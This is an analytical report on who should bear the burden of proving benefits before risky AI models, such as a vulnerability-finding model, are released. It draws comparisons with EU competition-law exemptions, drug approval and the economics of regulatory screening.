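# Who must prove the benefits: burden of proof for permitting risky AI deployments

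## What a burden of proof is and why exemption regimes are the comparison

A burden of proof is the duty to convince the decision-maker. If the evidence does not settle the matter, the side with the burden loses. Courts use burdens of proof to decide lawsuits, and regulators use them to decide which business agreements, medicines or chemicals to permit. Governments could likewise require an artificial intelligence developer to prove, before releasing a model with a dangerous capability, that the release will bring real benefits and that these will reach the people who bear the risk.

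For example, in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human researchers (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic did not offer the model to the public. According to its *Claude Project Glasswing*, it gave access to launch partners such as Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that defenders would have a head start. The danger was equally clear, because a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI agents the year before to attack roughly 30 targets around the world, with the AI doing most of the tactical work (Fortune, 2026).

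In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations. It wanted to make the capability generally available, but acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that this would take highly robust safeguards against misuse, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. By October it had settled on blocking most cybersecurity work in the models open to everyone and letting vetted security teams apply for one of three tiers with fewer blocks (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

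A developer might want to go further and release such a model to everyone with its blocks removed, arguing that defenders will gain more than attackers. A regulator could require the developer to prove this, or it could allow the release unless someone proves that attackers will gain more. So far, the companies have decided much of this themselves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described a new center of power in which AI developers help determine which defenders get the strongest tools.

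### The vocabulary

One dispute about overtime pay illustrates most of the terms. American employers generally owe overtime to anyone who works more than 40 hours a week. That is the default rule, which applies if nobody proves anything. For a risky activity, the default is that the law either allows it or forbids it. Congress also wrote exemptions, which permit otherwise forbidden conduct when stated conditions are met. One of them covers "outside salesmen", who mainly make sales and regularly work away from the employer's premises. An employer who relies on this exemption must prove that it applies.

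A food distributor near Washington, D.C., tried to prove that its sales representatives were outside salesmen, who are exempt from overtime pay. The representatives managed inventory and took orders in grocery stores, and the company did not deny that they had worked more than 40 hours a week without overtime. The trial judge required "clear and convincing" evidence for the exemption, found that the company had not supplied it, and ordered the company to pay. In *E.M.D. Sales v. Carrera* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the standard of proof, which is how convincing the evidence must be. The justices unanimously chose the lower standard that American civil courts normally use, under which the employer only has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. The default rule, the exemption and the side with the burden stayed the same, but the change in standard gave the company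 another chance, and the justices left it to the lower court to decide whether it would still lose.

The burden of production is a lesser duty to put forward enough evidence for a point to be considered at all. It is easy to confuse with the burden of proof because the same party often has both, but in American job-discrimination suits they fall on different parties. Once an employee has made out a basic case, the employer must produce evidence of a legitimate reason for its decision, but it does not have to convince the court that this was the real reason. The employee has the burden of proof throughout the trial. Prakken and Sartor, who model legal argument in formal logic, explain that a party that fails to produce evidence loses the issue as a matter of law, while a party that does produce it can still lose when the issue is decided on the merits.

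Lawmakers deciding which side bears the burden traditionally start from the rule that whoever asserts a fact must prove it. Kalintiri (2015), in *The Allocation of the Legal Burden of Proof in Article 101 TFEU*, a study of European competition cases, explains that someone who wants to change the status quo therefore usually has to justify the change, and someone who relies on a defense usually has to establish it. The burden can shift because it may make sense to put it on the party with better information, or because no one should have to prove something that is impossible or nearly impossible to prove.

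These principles do not settle the AI case by themselves. Several favor placing the burden on the developer, which asserts that defenders will gain, wants to change the status quo, and holds most of the test results. But a critic who predicts a wave of attacks is also asserting something, and requiring proof of what millions of strangers will do with a model could come close to demanding the impossible proof that the law is supposed to avoid.

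### When the burden decides the outcome

The burden of proof matters only when the evidence doesn't clearly favor one side. In *Delaware Coach Co. v. Savage*, a trolley coach had collided with another vehicle at a traffic light. Disinterested, intelligent witnesses on each side gave accounts that no one could reconcile. The judge was sure that at least one driver had been negligent but could not tell which, so the company that had sued lost.

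A dispute over schooling for a disabled child in Maryland shows even more clearly how the burden of proof can change an outcome, because the same administrative judge decided the case twice. The parents thought the school district's plan for their son was inadequate and wanted the district to pay for a private school. The judge considered the evidence close, held that the parents had the burden, and ruled for the district. A federal court then moved the burden to the district. The judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents. In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court put the burden back on whichever side seeks relief, here the parents.

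In the same opinion, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that very few cases end with the evidence exactly balanced. If that were also true of decisions about AI releases, it would rarely matter who has the burden of proof.

There are two reasons to think it isn't, and the first is arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability, in the regulator's judgment, that a release will on balance benefit the people it puts at risk, and let *T* be the standard of proof, expressed as a probability. If the developer has the burden, the release goes ahead only when *p* > *T*. If an objector has to prove the opposite to the same standard, the release stops only when 1 − *p* > *T*, or *p* < 1 − *T*. So who has the burden decides the outcome whenever *p* is between 1 − *T* and *T*. With *T* at 50 percent, that range is a single point, the exact tie. With *T* at 75 percent (an illustrative number, since courts don't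 usually put figures on their standards), it runs from 25 to 75 percent and covers many cases.

The other reason is that a court usually asks about past events, for which there are witnesses and documents, while a regulator deciding on a release has to predict effects that depend on what other people do. Finding a flaw in a program protects nobody until someone repairs it, and Anthropic wrote in June that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. The regulator also doesn't know how quickly attackers will adapt. Much of the evidence on these questions will exist only once people are using the model.

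Limited use provides less evidence of benefits than one might hope. Six months into the restricted program, Todd reviewed the public numbers in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Anthropic's count of the flaws its partners had found came from a survey of only some partners, fewer than half of whom disclosed how many flaws they had patched. Outside researchers used a public ledger, whose data cannot be compared directly with the survey. Defenders may still have gained, but anyone ruling on the matter in October would have relied largely on incomplete evidence.

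A burden of proof applies as much when evidence is missing as when it is balanced. The New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* takes its definition from a standard law dictionary, and that definition covers questions on which there is no evidence or whose answer is too difficult to find. This is probably the usual situation for a new technology, although that is an inference from how such evidence arises, not a measured frequency. It will be less true of some releases, since a developer proposing a modest upgrade to a model that hospitals have used for two years may have plenty of evidence.

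A regulator can answer "not yet" or "only for these users", but a court must decide for one side. As *The Jury and the Risk of Nonpersuasion* puts it, there are "no ties or sudden death overtimes in litigation". While the regulator's decision is pending, however, the default rule applies. If that rule forbids release, a hospital that could have used the model to find security holes in its network has to go without it. If the rule allows release, the model is already out while the regulator decides.

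The burden also affects what evidence is available. A court cannot investigate for itself, as *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* points out, so a burden of proof in effect assigns the work of bringing evidence. A developer that loses if it presents no evidence has a reason to measure how many flaws its partners repaired, when it could otherwise stop at counting the flaws they found.

### Proving safety and proving benefit

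Proposals to license AI often combine two different requirements. *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, an open letter to members of the U.S. Congress from the advocacy groups Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, calls for a federal system that would refuse to authorize an advanced model unless its developer can show that the model is safe, reliable and ethically sound, and also that "its potential benefits outweigh its risks". The first requirement is about whether the deployment is safe enough, and the second is about what it is good for. The second is a rather soft test, because a potential benefit may never arrive and the test doesn't specify who should receive it.

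A developer can prove that a release is safe without proving that it is beneficial, or the reverse. If Anthropic had built safeguards that reliably stopped attackers from misusing its model, that would have shown the release to be safe enough, but not that defenders repair more flaws as a result. If it instead had solid data that the partner companies had cut their losses from break-ins by half, the benefit would be real, but the model might still be too dangerous to release publicly. The benefit might also go to the wrong people. For most of the organizations that joined in June, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Nearly all of those people have no contract with the developer and no say in the release. If a bank's losses fall while a small clinic running unscanned software faces better-equipped attackers, the total gain may be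 large, but the clinic's patients are still worse off.

This report is about who must prove benefit, which means showing that the gains are real and that they reach the affected parties, the people who bear the risk or cost, whether or not they are customers. This question can't be entirely separated from safety, because no deployment is perfectly safe and calling one "safe enough" always involves some judgment about what benefits justify the remaining risk. If the risk were negligible, there would be little reason to require proof of benefit. Nobody asks the maker of a chess program, for example, to show that chess is good for people. Requiring proof makes sense when the safeguards are decent but imperfect and any harm would fall on outsiders.

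This is harder in cybersecurity than in most fields because the hoped-for benefit is a kind of safety and comes from the same capability that creates the danger. A developer could therefore answer both questions with "defenders will gain." Keeping the burdens apart at least forces the developer to say whether a piece of evidence supports its claim about misuse (such as a test in which the model refuses to write an attack) or its claim about benefit (such as a count of repaired flaws).

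### Why competition law is the model

European competition law has for decades required firms to prove benefits to other people. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms that restrict competition, but allows an exemption for agreements that bring real improvements, give consumers a fair share of them, restrict no more than necessary and leave some competition in place. These consumers did not sign the agreement, but they pay if it raises prices. In a 1984 judgment about agreements in the book trade, which Kalintiri cites, the European Court of Justice already required firms seeking an exemption to produce the evidence for it.

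Under Article 2 of Regulation 1/2003, in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2009), the authority or party that alleges an infringement must first prove it. The firms then bear the burden of proving that the exemption applies. A similar rule for AI would answer the common complaint that a burden on developers would oblige them to justify every product they make, because someone else would first have to establish that a capability is risky enough to need justifying.

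Kalintiri argues that the European arrangement is artificial in making the authority prove an agreement's bad effects and the firms prove its good ones, since there is only one question, whether the agreement harms competition and consumers. On this view the firms should have only a burden of production: they would bring evidence of the gains, and the authority would have to persuade the court about the overall effect. The argument rests partly on the presumption of innocence, because these cases can end in heavy fines. That part applies poorly to AI, where refusing permission for a release punishes nobody, but the objection to dividing the effects applies very well. A model that finds flaws for both defenders and attackers has one net effect on the number of successful break-ins, and it isn't obvious how two parties could each prove half of it.

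The comparison is also loose on when proof is required. Under Regulation 1/2003, an agreement that meets the conditions for exemption is lawful without any prior decision by an authority. The firms judge for themselves whether it does, and have to prove it only if someone challenges them. A rule that made AI developers prove benefits before release would be stricter. The harms differ too, because a court can stop the higher prices that a bad agreement typically causes, and sometimes compensate for them, but it cannot undo the theft of a medical record.

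For harms of that kind, medicines and chemicals are the closer comparisons. They are the other two fields in which regulators have long decided what firms must prove about a risky product.

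## How placing the burden changes errors and who applies

A regulator can permit a product that turns out to do harm, or refuse one that would have done good. Moving the burden of proof onto the developer makes harmful releases rarer and mistaken refusals more common. How far it should move depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Suppose that a deployment brings a benefit *B* with probability *p* and otherwise does harm *H*, and count refusal as zero. The expected value of permission is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*, which is positive when

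*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

If *B* is 10 and *H* is 90, the regulator should permit the deployment only when it is more than 90 percent sure of the benefit. If the values are reversed, it need only be more than 10 percent sure.

The formula combines the burden and the standard of proof in one number. A threshold of 0.9 puts the burden on the developer, with a 90 percent standard. A threshold of 0.1 puts it on the objector, who must show that harm is at least 90 percent likely. The 50 percent standard of ordinary civil cases is right only if *B* and *H* are equal.

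Legal scholar Kaplow (2012) makes the same point in *Burden of Proof* about decisions on future conduct, such as licenses, drug approvals and mergers. Someone who administers a driving test should want to be much surer about an applicant who will carry hazardous substances than about an ordinary driver. Doctors already reason this way, and may recommend a harmless vitamin on a small chance that it helps but want near certainty before recommending a dangerous cancer treatment.

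The formula covers only the total gain, so a regulator would still have to check separately that the benefits reach the affected parties.

### The value of waiting

So far the only alternative to permission has been permanent refusal, but a regulator can often wait and learn more. Suppose that a year of study would reveal whether the deployment is beneficial, and that the delay would forfeit an amount *D* of the benefit. A regulator that waits will permit the deployment only if the news is good, so waiting is worth *p*(*B* − *D*). Immediate permission is still worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*, and it beats waiting only when

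*p* > *H* / (*D* + *H*)

A year's delay usually forfeits much less than the whole benefit, so this threshold is higher. In the favorable case, where *B* is 90 and *H* is 10, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 10/19, or about 0.53, if the delay loses a tenth of the benefit. In the unfavorable case, it rises from 0.9 to about 0.99. Economists call the advantage of keeping the decision open "the option value of waiting."

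This result depends on the harm being irreversible. The calculation assumes that mistakenly permitting the deployment causes all of *H*, even if the regulator discovers the mistake a year later. If the regulator could withdraw the product at that point, after only a tenth of the harm had occurred, the threshold in the favorable case would fall back to 1/(9 + 1), or 0.1. Once people have downloaded copies of an AI model, nobody can withdraw it the way a regulator can order a pharmacy to stop selling a pill.

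Waiting also has no option value if the regulator learns nothing in the meantime. When evidence comes only from use, a year of delay loses *D* and leaves *p* unchanged. A small, closely monitored release may then be the only way to learn.

### Why burden the side with the data

Choosing the right threshold doesn't help much if the regulator can't estimate *p*, and the developer holds most of the test results. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why a seller might voluntarily reveal even unflattering information.

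Suppose ten developers have products with benefits scored from 1 to 10, one at each score. Each can prove its own score, and none can fake one. If everyone stays silent, the regulator assumes the average, 5.5, so every developer with a 6 or better gains by publishing. The remaining scores, 1 to 5, average 3, so the developers with a 4 or a 5 publish too. This continues until only the developer with the lowest score has nothing to gain by publishing, so the regulator can treat silence as a sign of low benefits.

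The argument holds only if proof is inexpensive and the regulator knows that the developer has the results. If some developers never ran the test, one with terrible results can pretend to be one of them. Worse, a developer that expects bad news has a reason not to run the test. Placing the burden of proof on developers removes the benefit of pretending not to have tested, because a developer without results is refused permission just like one that conceals them.

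A well-placed burden can also lower the cost of settling disputes. In *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, Hay and Spier model this effect and find that such a burden reduces the information the parties must send to the court. If both sides know what the evidence shows, the court needs to hear from only one of them. When the side with the burden presents nothing, the court can infer that the evidence was unfavorable to that side, and the other side spends nothing. This favors placing the burden on whoever can produce the evidence more cheaply. For laboratory tests of an unreleased model, that is clearly the developer. For evidence about attacks on hospitals, it is less clear, because the hospitals and their security firms may have better records.

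*A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens* (Sanchirico, 2008) reaches an almost opposite conclusion by asking how litigation affects what people do before any dispute arises. When the evidence concerns one party's behavior, that party has the strongest incentive to behave well if the burden is on its opponent. That could matter if the question were whether a developer had taken enough care. It matters less for predicting whether hospitals will benefit, which isn't mainly a question about the developer's past conduct.

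Most of Kaplow's article is also about past conduct. Punishing people on weaker evidence deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages good ones, because innocent people fear that a court will mistake their conduct for something worse. The best threshold depends on how many acts of each kind would stop and how much they matter. The evidence required should range from fairly weak, when the harm is extreme and easy to deter and there is little good activity to discourage, to very strong, when the opposite is true.

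Under an approval regime, a refusal stops a particular product, and the prospect of refusal discourages companies from developing others. Kaplow points out that refusals stop an essentially random selection of the products whose evidence lies near the threshold, including some very valuable ones, whereas the companies that give up in advance are those with the least to gain from going ahead.

### Approval as a screen on applicants

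A good approval test can therefore do much of its work before the regulator sees any data. The economist Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, treats approval as a game between a regulator and a company that knows whether its product works. A trial costs the company *C*, and approval would earn it *R*. A worthless product passes by luck with probability *α*, the false-approval rate. A company with a worthless product will apply if

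*αR* > *C*

The regulator can keep all such companies away by holding *α* below *C*/*R*. If a trial costs $20 million and the product would earn $1 billion, the limit is 0.02, because a one-in-fifty chance of $1 billion is worth exactly what the trial costs. If the product would earn $10 billion, the limit falls to 0.002.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) extends Tetenov's result and shows how many worthless drugs a regulator can approve by ignoring it. In the paper's example, 5 percent of worthless drugs and 80 percent of effective ones pass a $10 million trial. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a worthless drug would lose $5 million on average by running the trial, so no such company applies and every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company would gain $40 million on average, so it applies. With 20 worthless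 drugs for every effective one, 56 percent of the approved drugs would then be worthless.

The trial is the same in both cases, and so is its false-approval rate, the 5 percent chance that a worthless product will pass. The *p* in the threshold formula is the chance that a product is good, given the evidence the regulator has seen. In the example, *p* for a drug that has passed is 100 percent when profits are small and 44 percent when they are large. If a regulator wanted to be 90 percent sure that a drug was good, a pass would meet that standard when profits are small but fall far short of it when they are large.

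Bayesian statistics estimates *p* more directly, by combining trial data with earlier evidence. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on Bayesian trials of medical devices in 2010 but, according to Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026), held back on drugs until recently. An FDA draft now covers using these methods as the main support for a drug's safety and effectiveness. Bayesian methods don't remove the screening problem, because a regulator that relaxes its rule also changes which products companies submit, and an estimate based on past applicants can miss that change.

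Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, applies the rule to actual drugs, using rough figures. The average late-stage trial program cost $119.2 million, and Tetenov estimated profits at $802 million, the average research cost per approved drug. Drugs in the top tenth by sales earned about 5.5 times the average. The table compares these cases with the two simpler ones.

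| Case | Trial cost | Earnings after approval | Highest false-approval rate that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap trial, large market | $20 million | $1 billion | 2% |
| Cheap trial, very large market | $20 million | $10 billion | 0.2% |
| Average drug | $119.2 million | $802 million | 14.9% |
| Top-selling drug | $119.2 million | about $4.4 billion | 2.7% |

The required standard of proof thus rises with the money at stake, even if the possible harm stays the same. A fixed threshold such as the 5 percent level is too strict for some products and too weak for others. Tetenov notes that one could justify 5 percent by treating every false approval as 19 times as bad as a false refusal, but that ratio seems unlikely to hold for both headache pills and cancer drugs.

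Even strict rules may not deter applicants with ineffective products when the potential revenue is very large. Bates and colleagues considered a simplified version of the FDA's usual demand for two successful trials, which a placebo would pass about once in 1,600 attempts. If the trials cost $50 million in total, submitting a placebo that could earn $10 billion would lose $44 million on average. If it could earn $100 billion, submitting it would gain about $13 million on average. They also considered a much looser rule that requires only one success in two trials, under which submitting the $10 billion placebo would gain $444 million on average. The FDA is normally stricter than this, but it did approve the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial with a statistically significant result and one without.

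A regulator that can't lower *α* enough could change the payoff instead. Bates and colleagues propose a license that caps a company's profit according to the strength of its evidence. A company running a $20 million trial might choose a cap of $1 billion, which it gets only if the trial produces a result that a worthless product would produce one time in 50. Or it might choose a cap of $10 billion, which requires a result that a worthless product would produce one time in 500. Either way, the expected cap for a worthless product is no more than the $20 million the company paid for the trial.

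Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extend this idea to evidence that arrives in stages. A company could earn $500 million on reaching the one-in-50 level and another $5 billion on reaching the one-in-500 level. If the product is worthless, the company's expected earnings from each level are at most $10 million, so the total again matches the entry cost, whenever the company decides to stop. Adopting this scheme would be a big change, since the FDA doesn't limit drug profits.

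### Where the screen leaks

The rule assumes that the company pays the full cost of every attempt. On that assumption, repetition doesn't help the company, because if one attempt loses money on average, so do twenty. If repeat attempts cost almost nothing, repetition can be profitable. At a false-approval rate of 2 percent, 20 independent attempts give a worthless product a 33 percent chance of at least one approval. If approval is worth $1 billion, that chance is worth about $330 million.

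Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus reach a matching conclusion in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* for studies that test several hypotheses. The less each extra hypothesis adds to the cost of research, the stricter a regulator's tests need to be, and the regulator needs no correction if costs rise in proportion to the number of hypotheses. Regulators often need stricter tests for software evaluations, because a developer that has built an evaluation can usually run it again for very little money.

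Selective reporting has a similar effect, because a company can run many trials and show the regulator only the best one. Michaillat and McCloskey, in *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, observe that researchers pursue significant results because these bring greater rewards. Significant results then become too common, so a regulator that trusts the reported error rate will approve more worthless products than it expects. To compensate, it has to require stronger evidence or make companies register every trial before it starts.

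AI providers can sometimes also get through a screen by mixing models that would each fail it. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a hypothetical regulator that sees only a system's outputs. Suppose a rule requires more than 70 percent accuracy in both English and Spanish. One model scores 95 in English and 50 in Spanish, and another scores the reverse. A provider that picks between them at random for each question averages 72.5 in both languages and passes without improving either model. Checklists with several requirements are typically open to this.

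Bluffing is also harder in real markets than the formula suggests. Bates and colleagues acknowledge leaving out lawsuits, damaged reputations and insurers who won't pay much for a doubtful drug. Companies seldom know for certain that a product is worthless, but Tetenov shows that, under some additional assumptions, the same rule still deters those that are merely pessimistic. Nobody knows how many companies the rule deters, because those that don't apply leave no record.

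The screen can also keep out good products. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models companies that choose the size of their trials. It counts an effective drug that never reaches the market as an error, whether the regulator rejected it or the company never applied. Using data on three major drug categories, the paper finds that the usual 5 percent significance level fits drugs with median revenues fairly well. Effective drugs with small markets, such as treatments for rare diseases, are most at risk of never reaching patients, because expected sales may not cover the cost of the trial.

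### The cost of refusing good products

The best-known attempt to measure this loss is the economist Sam Peltzman's 1973 study of the American drug amendments of 1962, which required companies to prove that a new drug works before selling it. He found that companies introduced an average of 42 drugs with new active compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic magazine profile, Peltzman concluded that the amendments had halved the number of new drugs and doubled the cost of developing one. He also concluded that weaker competition cost consumers another $50 million a year, and that the net cost was $300 million to $400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented. Other critics spoke of a "drug lag". A history from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that drug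 development took a couple of years in the early 1960s and most of a decade by the mid-1970s.

Peltzman also concluded that the share of ineffective drugs had not fallen. This may be the most damaging claim, because a working screen should remove ineffective drugs much faster than good ones. If the numbers of both fell at the same rate, the amendments acted more like a tax on all new drugs.

Economists disputed the method, and McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a formal comment on it in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. One difficulty is that a before-and-after comparison attributes the effects of everything else that changed to the law. The sedative thalidomide had just caused thousands of severe birth defects, and companies might have become more cautious under any law. Chemists may also have already discovered the drugs that were easier to find. Later researchers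 therefore used the British drug industry as a control, because it faced different rules but drew on much the same science.

The missing drugs are also hard to value. Peltzman relied partly on what buyers had been willing to pay for new drugs, but Congress had acted because it doubted that doctors and patients could tell which drugs worked. The fall in new drugs is therefore much better established than the estimate of the resulting loss.

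More recent evidence supports the general worry. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits for health and the wider economy. It also argues that any accounting of FDA rules has to include the unproven treatments people turn to while they wait. In the threshold formula, this means refusal isn't always worth zero. If people denied a product use something worse, the regulator should accept a lower *p*.

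A pandemic vaccine is an extreme case. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) looked for a rule that would also cover ordinary diseases. They used American data on the burden of each disease to weigh the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one, then calculated the false-approval rate that would minimize the total expected harm. In the working-paper version, the best rate for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no existing therapy, was 27.9 percent, compared with the conventional 2.5 percent. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, even 2.5 percent was too lenient.

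Bates and colleagues object that this calculation ignores how companies would respond. With a false-approval rate of 27.9 percent and a $20 million trial, testing a worthless drug is profitable on average once approval is worth more than about $72 million. Companies have plenty of abandoned compounds to try, and the more of them they submit, the less a desperate patient can infer from an approval.

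Both sides have a point, and they disagree largely about how many bad products companies would submit under a laxer rule. Tetenov describes the supply of bad ideas as almost unlimited, in which case the regulator should deter nearly all of them. A regulator that expects fewer bad products does better with a somewhat laxer rule, which lets a few slightly harmful products through but gives every good one a better chance. The choice is hardest for treatments for a deadly disease with a lucrative market, because the patients' need is a reason to lower the standard of proof and the company's potential profit is a reason to raise it.

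## The four conditions for exempting an agreement between competitors

Suppose two rival tire makers agree to develop a safer tire together. The tire is made of separate cells, so a puncture in one doesn't make the whole tire collapse, and drivers no longer need to carry a spare. Each company will close its own research project, share its technology with the other, and sell the new tire through a joint venture. The tire comes from an example in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 81(3) of the Treaty* (2004), which use the old number for Article 101(3). The other details are illustrative.

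The agreement could give drivers a better tire, but it also ends the rivalry between two research projects. Once an objector, usually a competition authority, has proved that the agreement restricts competition, the firms must prove all four conditions for an exemption: a real gain, a fair share of that gain for consumers, no restrictions beyond those indispensable to achieving it, and no elimination of competition. The agreement isn't exempt if the firms fail to prove any one of these, but an authority can't require them to meet a fifth condition.

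Article 2 of Regulation 1/2003 covers national as well as European proceedings, so a competitor that sues in a national court has to prove the restriction, just as the Commission would. *The Competition Act 1998 and Other Enactments (Amendment) Regulations 2004* (2004) put the burden of proving an exemption from the United Kingdom's domestic law on the firms claiming it, as Article 2 does for European law.

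### Proving the restriction

For most agreements, the authority must show that the agreement will probably have a significant negative effect on prices, output, innovation, variety or quality, compared with what would have happened without it. That normally means defining the market and assessing the firms' position in it and how easily others could enter. If the tire makers together have 45 percent of sales and both research projects were promising, the authority could argue that drivers have lost a second new tire and the competition that would have kept both tires' prices down.

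Firms can dispute that their agreement restricts competition before the question of benefits arises. According to the European Commission, two companies don't count as competitors in an activity that neither could realistically have carried out alone, given the financial risks and technical demands. The companies must provide evidence of this. If the authority fails to prove a restriction, the case ends, because companies may sign an agreement with no benefits as long as it doesn't restrict competition.

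The law presumes the effects of the most harmful types of agreement instead of requiring proof. Rivals who fix prices, limit output or divide up customers restrict competition "by object", in the Treaty's terms. The authority still has to prove what the firms agreed, and may have to examine the context, but it doesn't have to show that prices rose. The Commission justifies the presumption by the seriousness of these agreements and by experience that they tend to do harm. It calls the worst of them "hardcore" restrictions.

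Block exemptions are presumptions in the firms' favor. Joint research by competitors usually qualifies for one if their combined market share is no more than 25 percent. The firms then have to prove only that their agreement belongs to the exempted class. To withdraw the exemption from a particular agreement, an authority must prove that the agreement restricts competition and fails the four conditions. The tire makers' combined share is too large for this exemption, but that alone doesn't prove that they have restricted competition or would fail the conditions.

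### Proving the gain

Once the authority has proved a restriction, the tire makers must identify the gain, show how the agreement causes it, estimate how likely and how large it is, and explain how and when they will achieve it. For a cost saving, they must supply a figure and explain how they calculated it. For a better product, they must explain in detail why it is an objective improvement. They might submit puncture tests, an engineering plan showing what each side's technology contributes, and a timetable comparing the joint project with two separate projects.

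A cartel that cuts output will spend less on production and marketing, but the Commission doesn't count this as a gain, because nothing has become more efficient. Firms sometimes argue that higher profits from an agreement will let them invest more in research, but the Commission generally considers that link too indirect. An AI developer that defended a risky release by promising to spend the revenue on safety research would face the same objection. The Commission also rejects any claimed gain that the firms haven't backed with data it can verify.

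### Proving that the restrictions are indispensable

The Commission considers the third condition before consumers' fair share, because there is no point in weighing the effects of a restriction that the firms didn't need. To meet this condition, the firms have to show that the agreement as a whole is reasonably necessary for the gain, and then that each restriction in it is. The test for a clause is whether it makes the gain larger or more likely, and the firms can't meet it just by showing that they would have refused to sign without the clause.

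Firms can show that their agreement is indispensable without ruling out every theoretical alternative. The Commission says it won't second-guess their business judgment unless a realistic and less restrictive option is reasonably clear, in which case they must explain why that option would be significantly less efficient. The tire makers' obvious alternative is to license their technology to each other and keep competing. They could reply that engineers working side by side learn things that a license doesn't transfer. That reply is plausible, because the Commission presumes that an agreement is necessary when the gain comes from combining complementary technologies or skills.

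Particular clauses are more likely to fail. In one of the Commission's examples, a soft-drink producer with 40 percent of the market makes some customers buy only from it for five years, and argues that this helps it predict demand and save on storage. The claim very probably fails, since the producer could predict demand just as well by giving discounts for advance orders.

In another example, a maker of frozen pizza appoints a wholesaler as its exclusive distributor in one country, which cuts distribution costs by 30 percent. The contract also protects the wholesaler from the maker's distributors in other countries, who may not seek customers in its territory or fill unsolicited orders from there. The ban on seeking customers is likely to meet the conditions, because without it the wholesaler would have less reason to advertise the pizza. The ban on filling unsolicited orders is a hardcore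 restriction and is likely to fail them. If it does fail and a court can separate it from the rest of the contract, only that ban is void.

The tire makers could therefore keep their joint laboratory but have to drop a clause that fixes the price of their existing tires. A promise not to research rival designs might be exempt for a few years, because a restriction can be indispensable only for as long as the firms need to recover their investment.

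### Proving that competition will remain

No gain can make up for failing the fourth condition. The Commission reasons that rivalry drives firms to innovate, so the harm from eliminating it will eventually outweigh any short-term benefit. An authority has to look at how much competition existed before the agreement and how much the agreement removes. The weaker competition already was, the less the agreement has to remove to count as eliminating it.

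Market share alone doesn't decide whether a claim for exemption succeeds. In one of the Commission's examples, four shipping companies with more than 70 percent of a market coordinate their schedules and tariffs, and prices rise by 30 to 100 percent. Their claim fails because no newcomer enters and the remaining rivals add no significant capacity. In another, an appliance maker with 65 percent of its market forms a joint venture with a small rival that has invented a better motor. Together they have 70 percent, but their claim is likely to succeed because a large foreign manufacturer has just bought a local competitor, which gives it the service network it needed to enter.

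Firms that rely on such potential rivals have to identify them and show that they exert real competitive pressure. The tire makers would probably pass if several other manufacturers had similar projects. If theirs were the only two laboratories able to develop a puncture-resistant tire, they could fail even if the tire would save many lives.

### What the split burden leaves unclear

This division is hard to apply to some benefits. The Commission says it weighs good effects against bad ones only under Article 101(3), where the firms have the burden. Kalintiri shows that European courts have often considered benefits earlier. For example, they have accepted that some restrictions fall outside the prohibition because a firm needed them to enter a new market or to sell a business. If the tire makers argue that neither could have developed the tire alone, they are describing a benefit of the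 agreement and also denying that it restricts competition. Who has the burden then depends on whether this counts as an argument about the restriction, which the authority must prove, or about the benefit, which the firms must prove.

One proposed answer is to sort the benefits by type and leave gains such as economies of scale to the second stage. Kalintiri finds little support for this in the courts' practice and objects that it would treat lower production costs as a lesser kind of benefit. The split may also let an authority ignore evidence of benefits when someone other than the firms supplies it, such as a road-safety institute that has tested the new tire.

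Who bears the burden of proof matters most when the net effect is in doubt. Suppose the authority has proved that the agreement will add €4 to the price of a tire, and the evidence shows only that the extra safety is worth between €2 and €6, with no reason to favor either end. Under Article 2, the firms lose. If they had only a burden of production, as Kalintiri proposes, the authority would lose, because it has not shown that drivers are worse off overall.

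Kalintiri's proposal would also give firms less reason to generate new evidence, since even a vague estimate could leave the authority with a doubt it can't remove. That is a serious drawback when only the firms can run the tests. The Commission is revising the regulation, and MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025) described a planned proposal on authorities' procedural and fining powers.

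### Whether the worst agreements can ever qualify

The presumption against hardcore restrictions concerns the first stage, so in theory price fixers can still try to prove the four conditions. In its 2004 guidelines, the Commission accepts this but considers success unlikely. Price fixing raises prices without creating anything of value, so it generally fails the first two conditions, and usually the indispensability condition too. Bailey firmly states in *Reinvigorating the Role of Article 101(3) Under Regulation 1/2003* that European law has no category of agreement that is illegal whatever its benefits.

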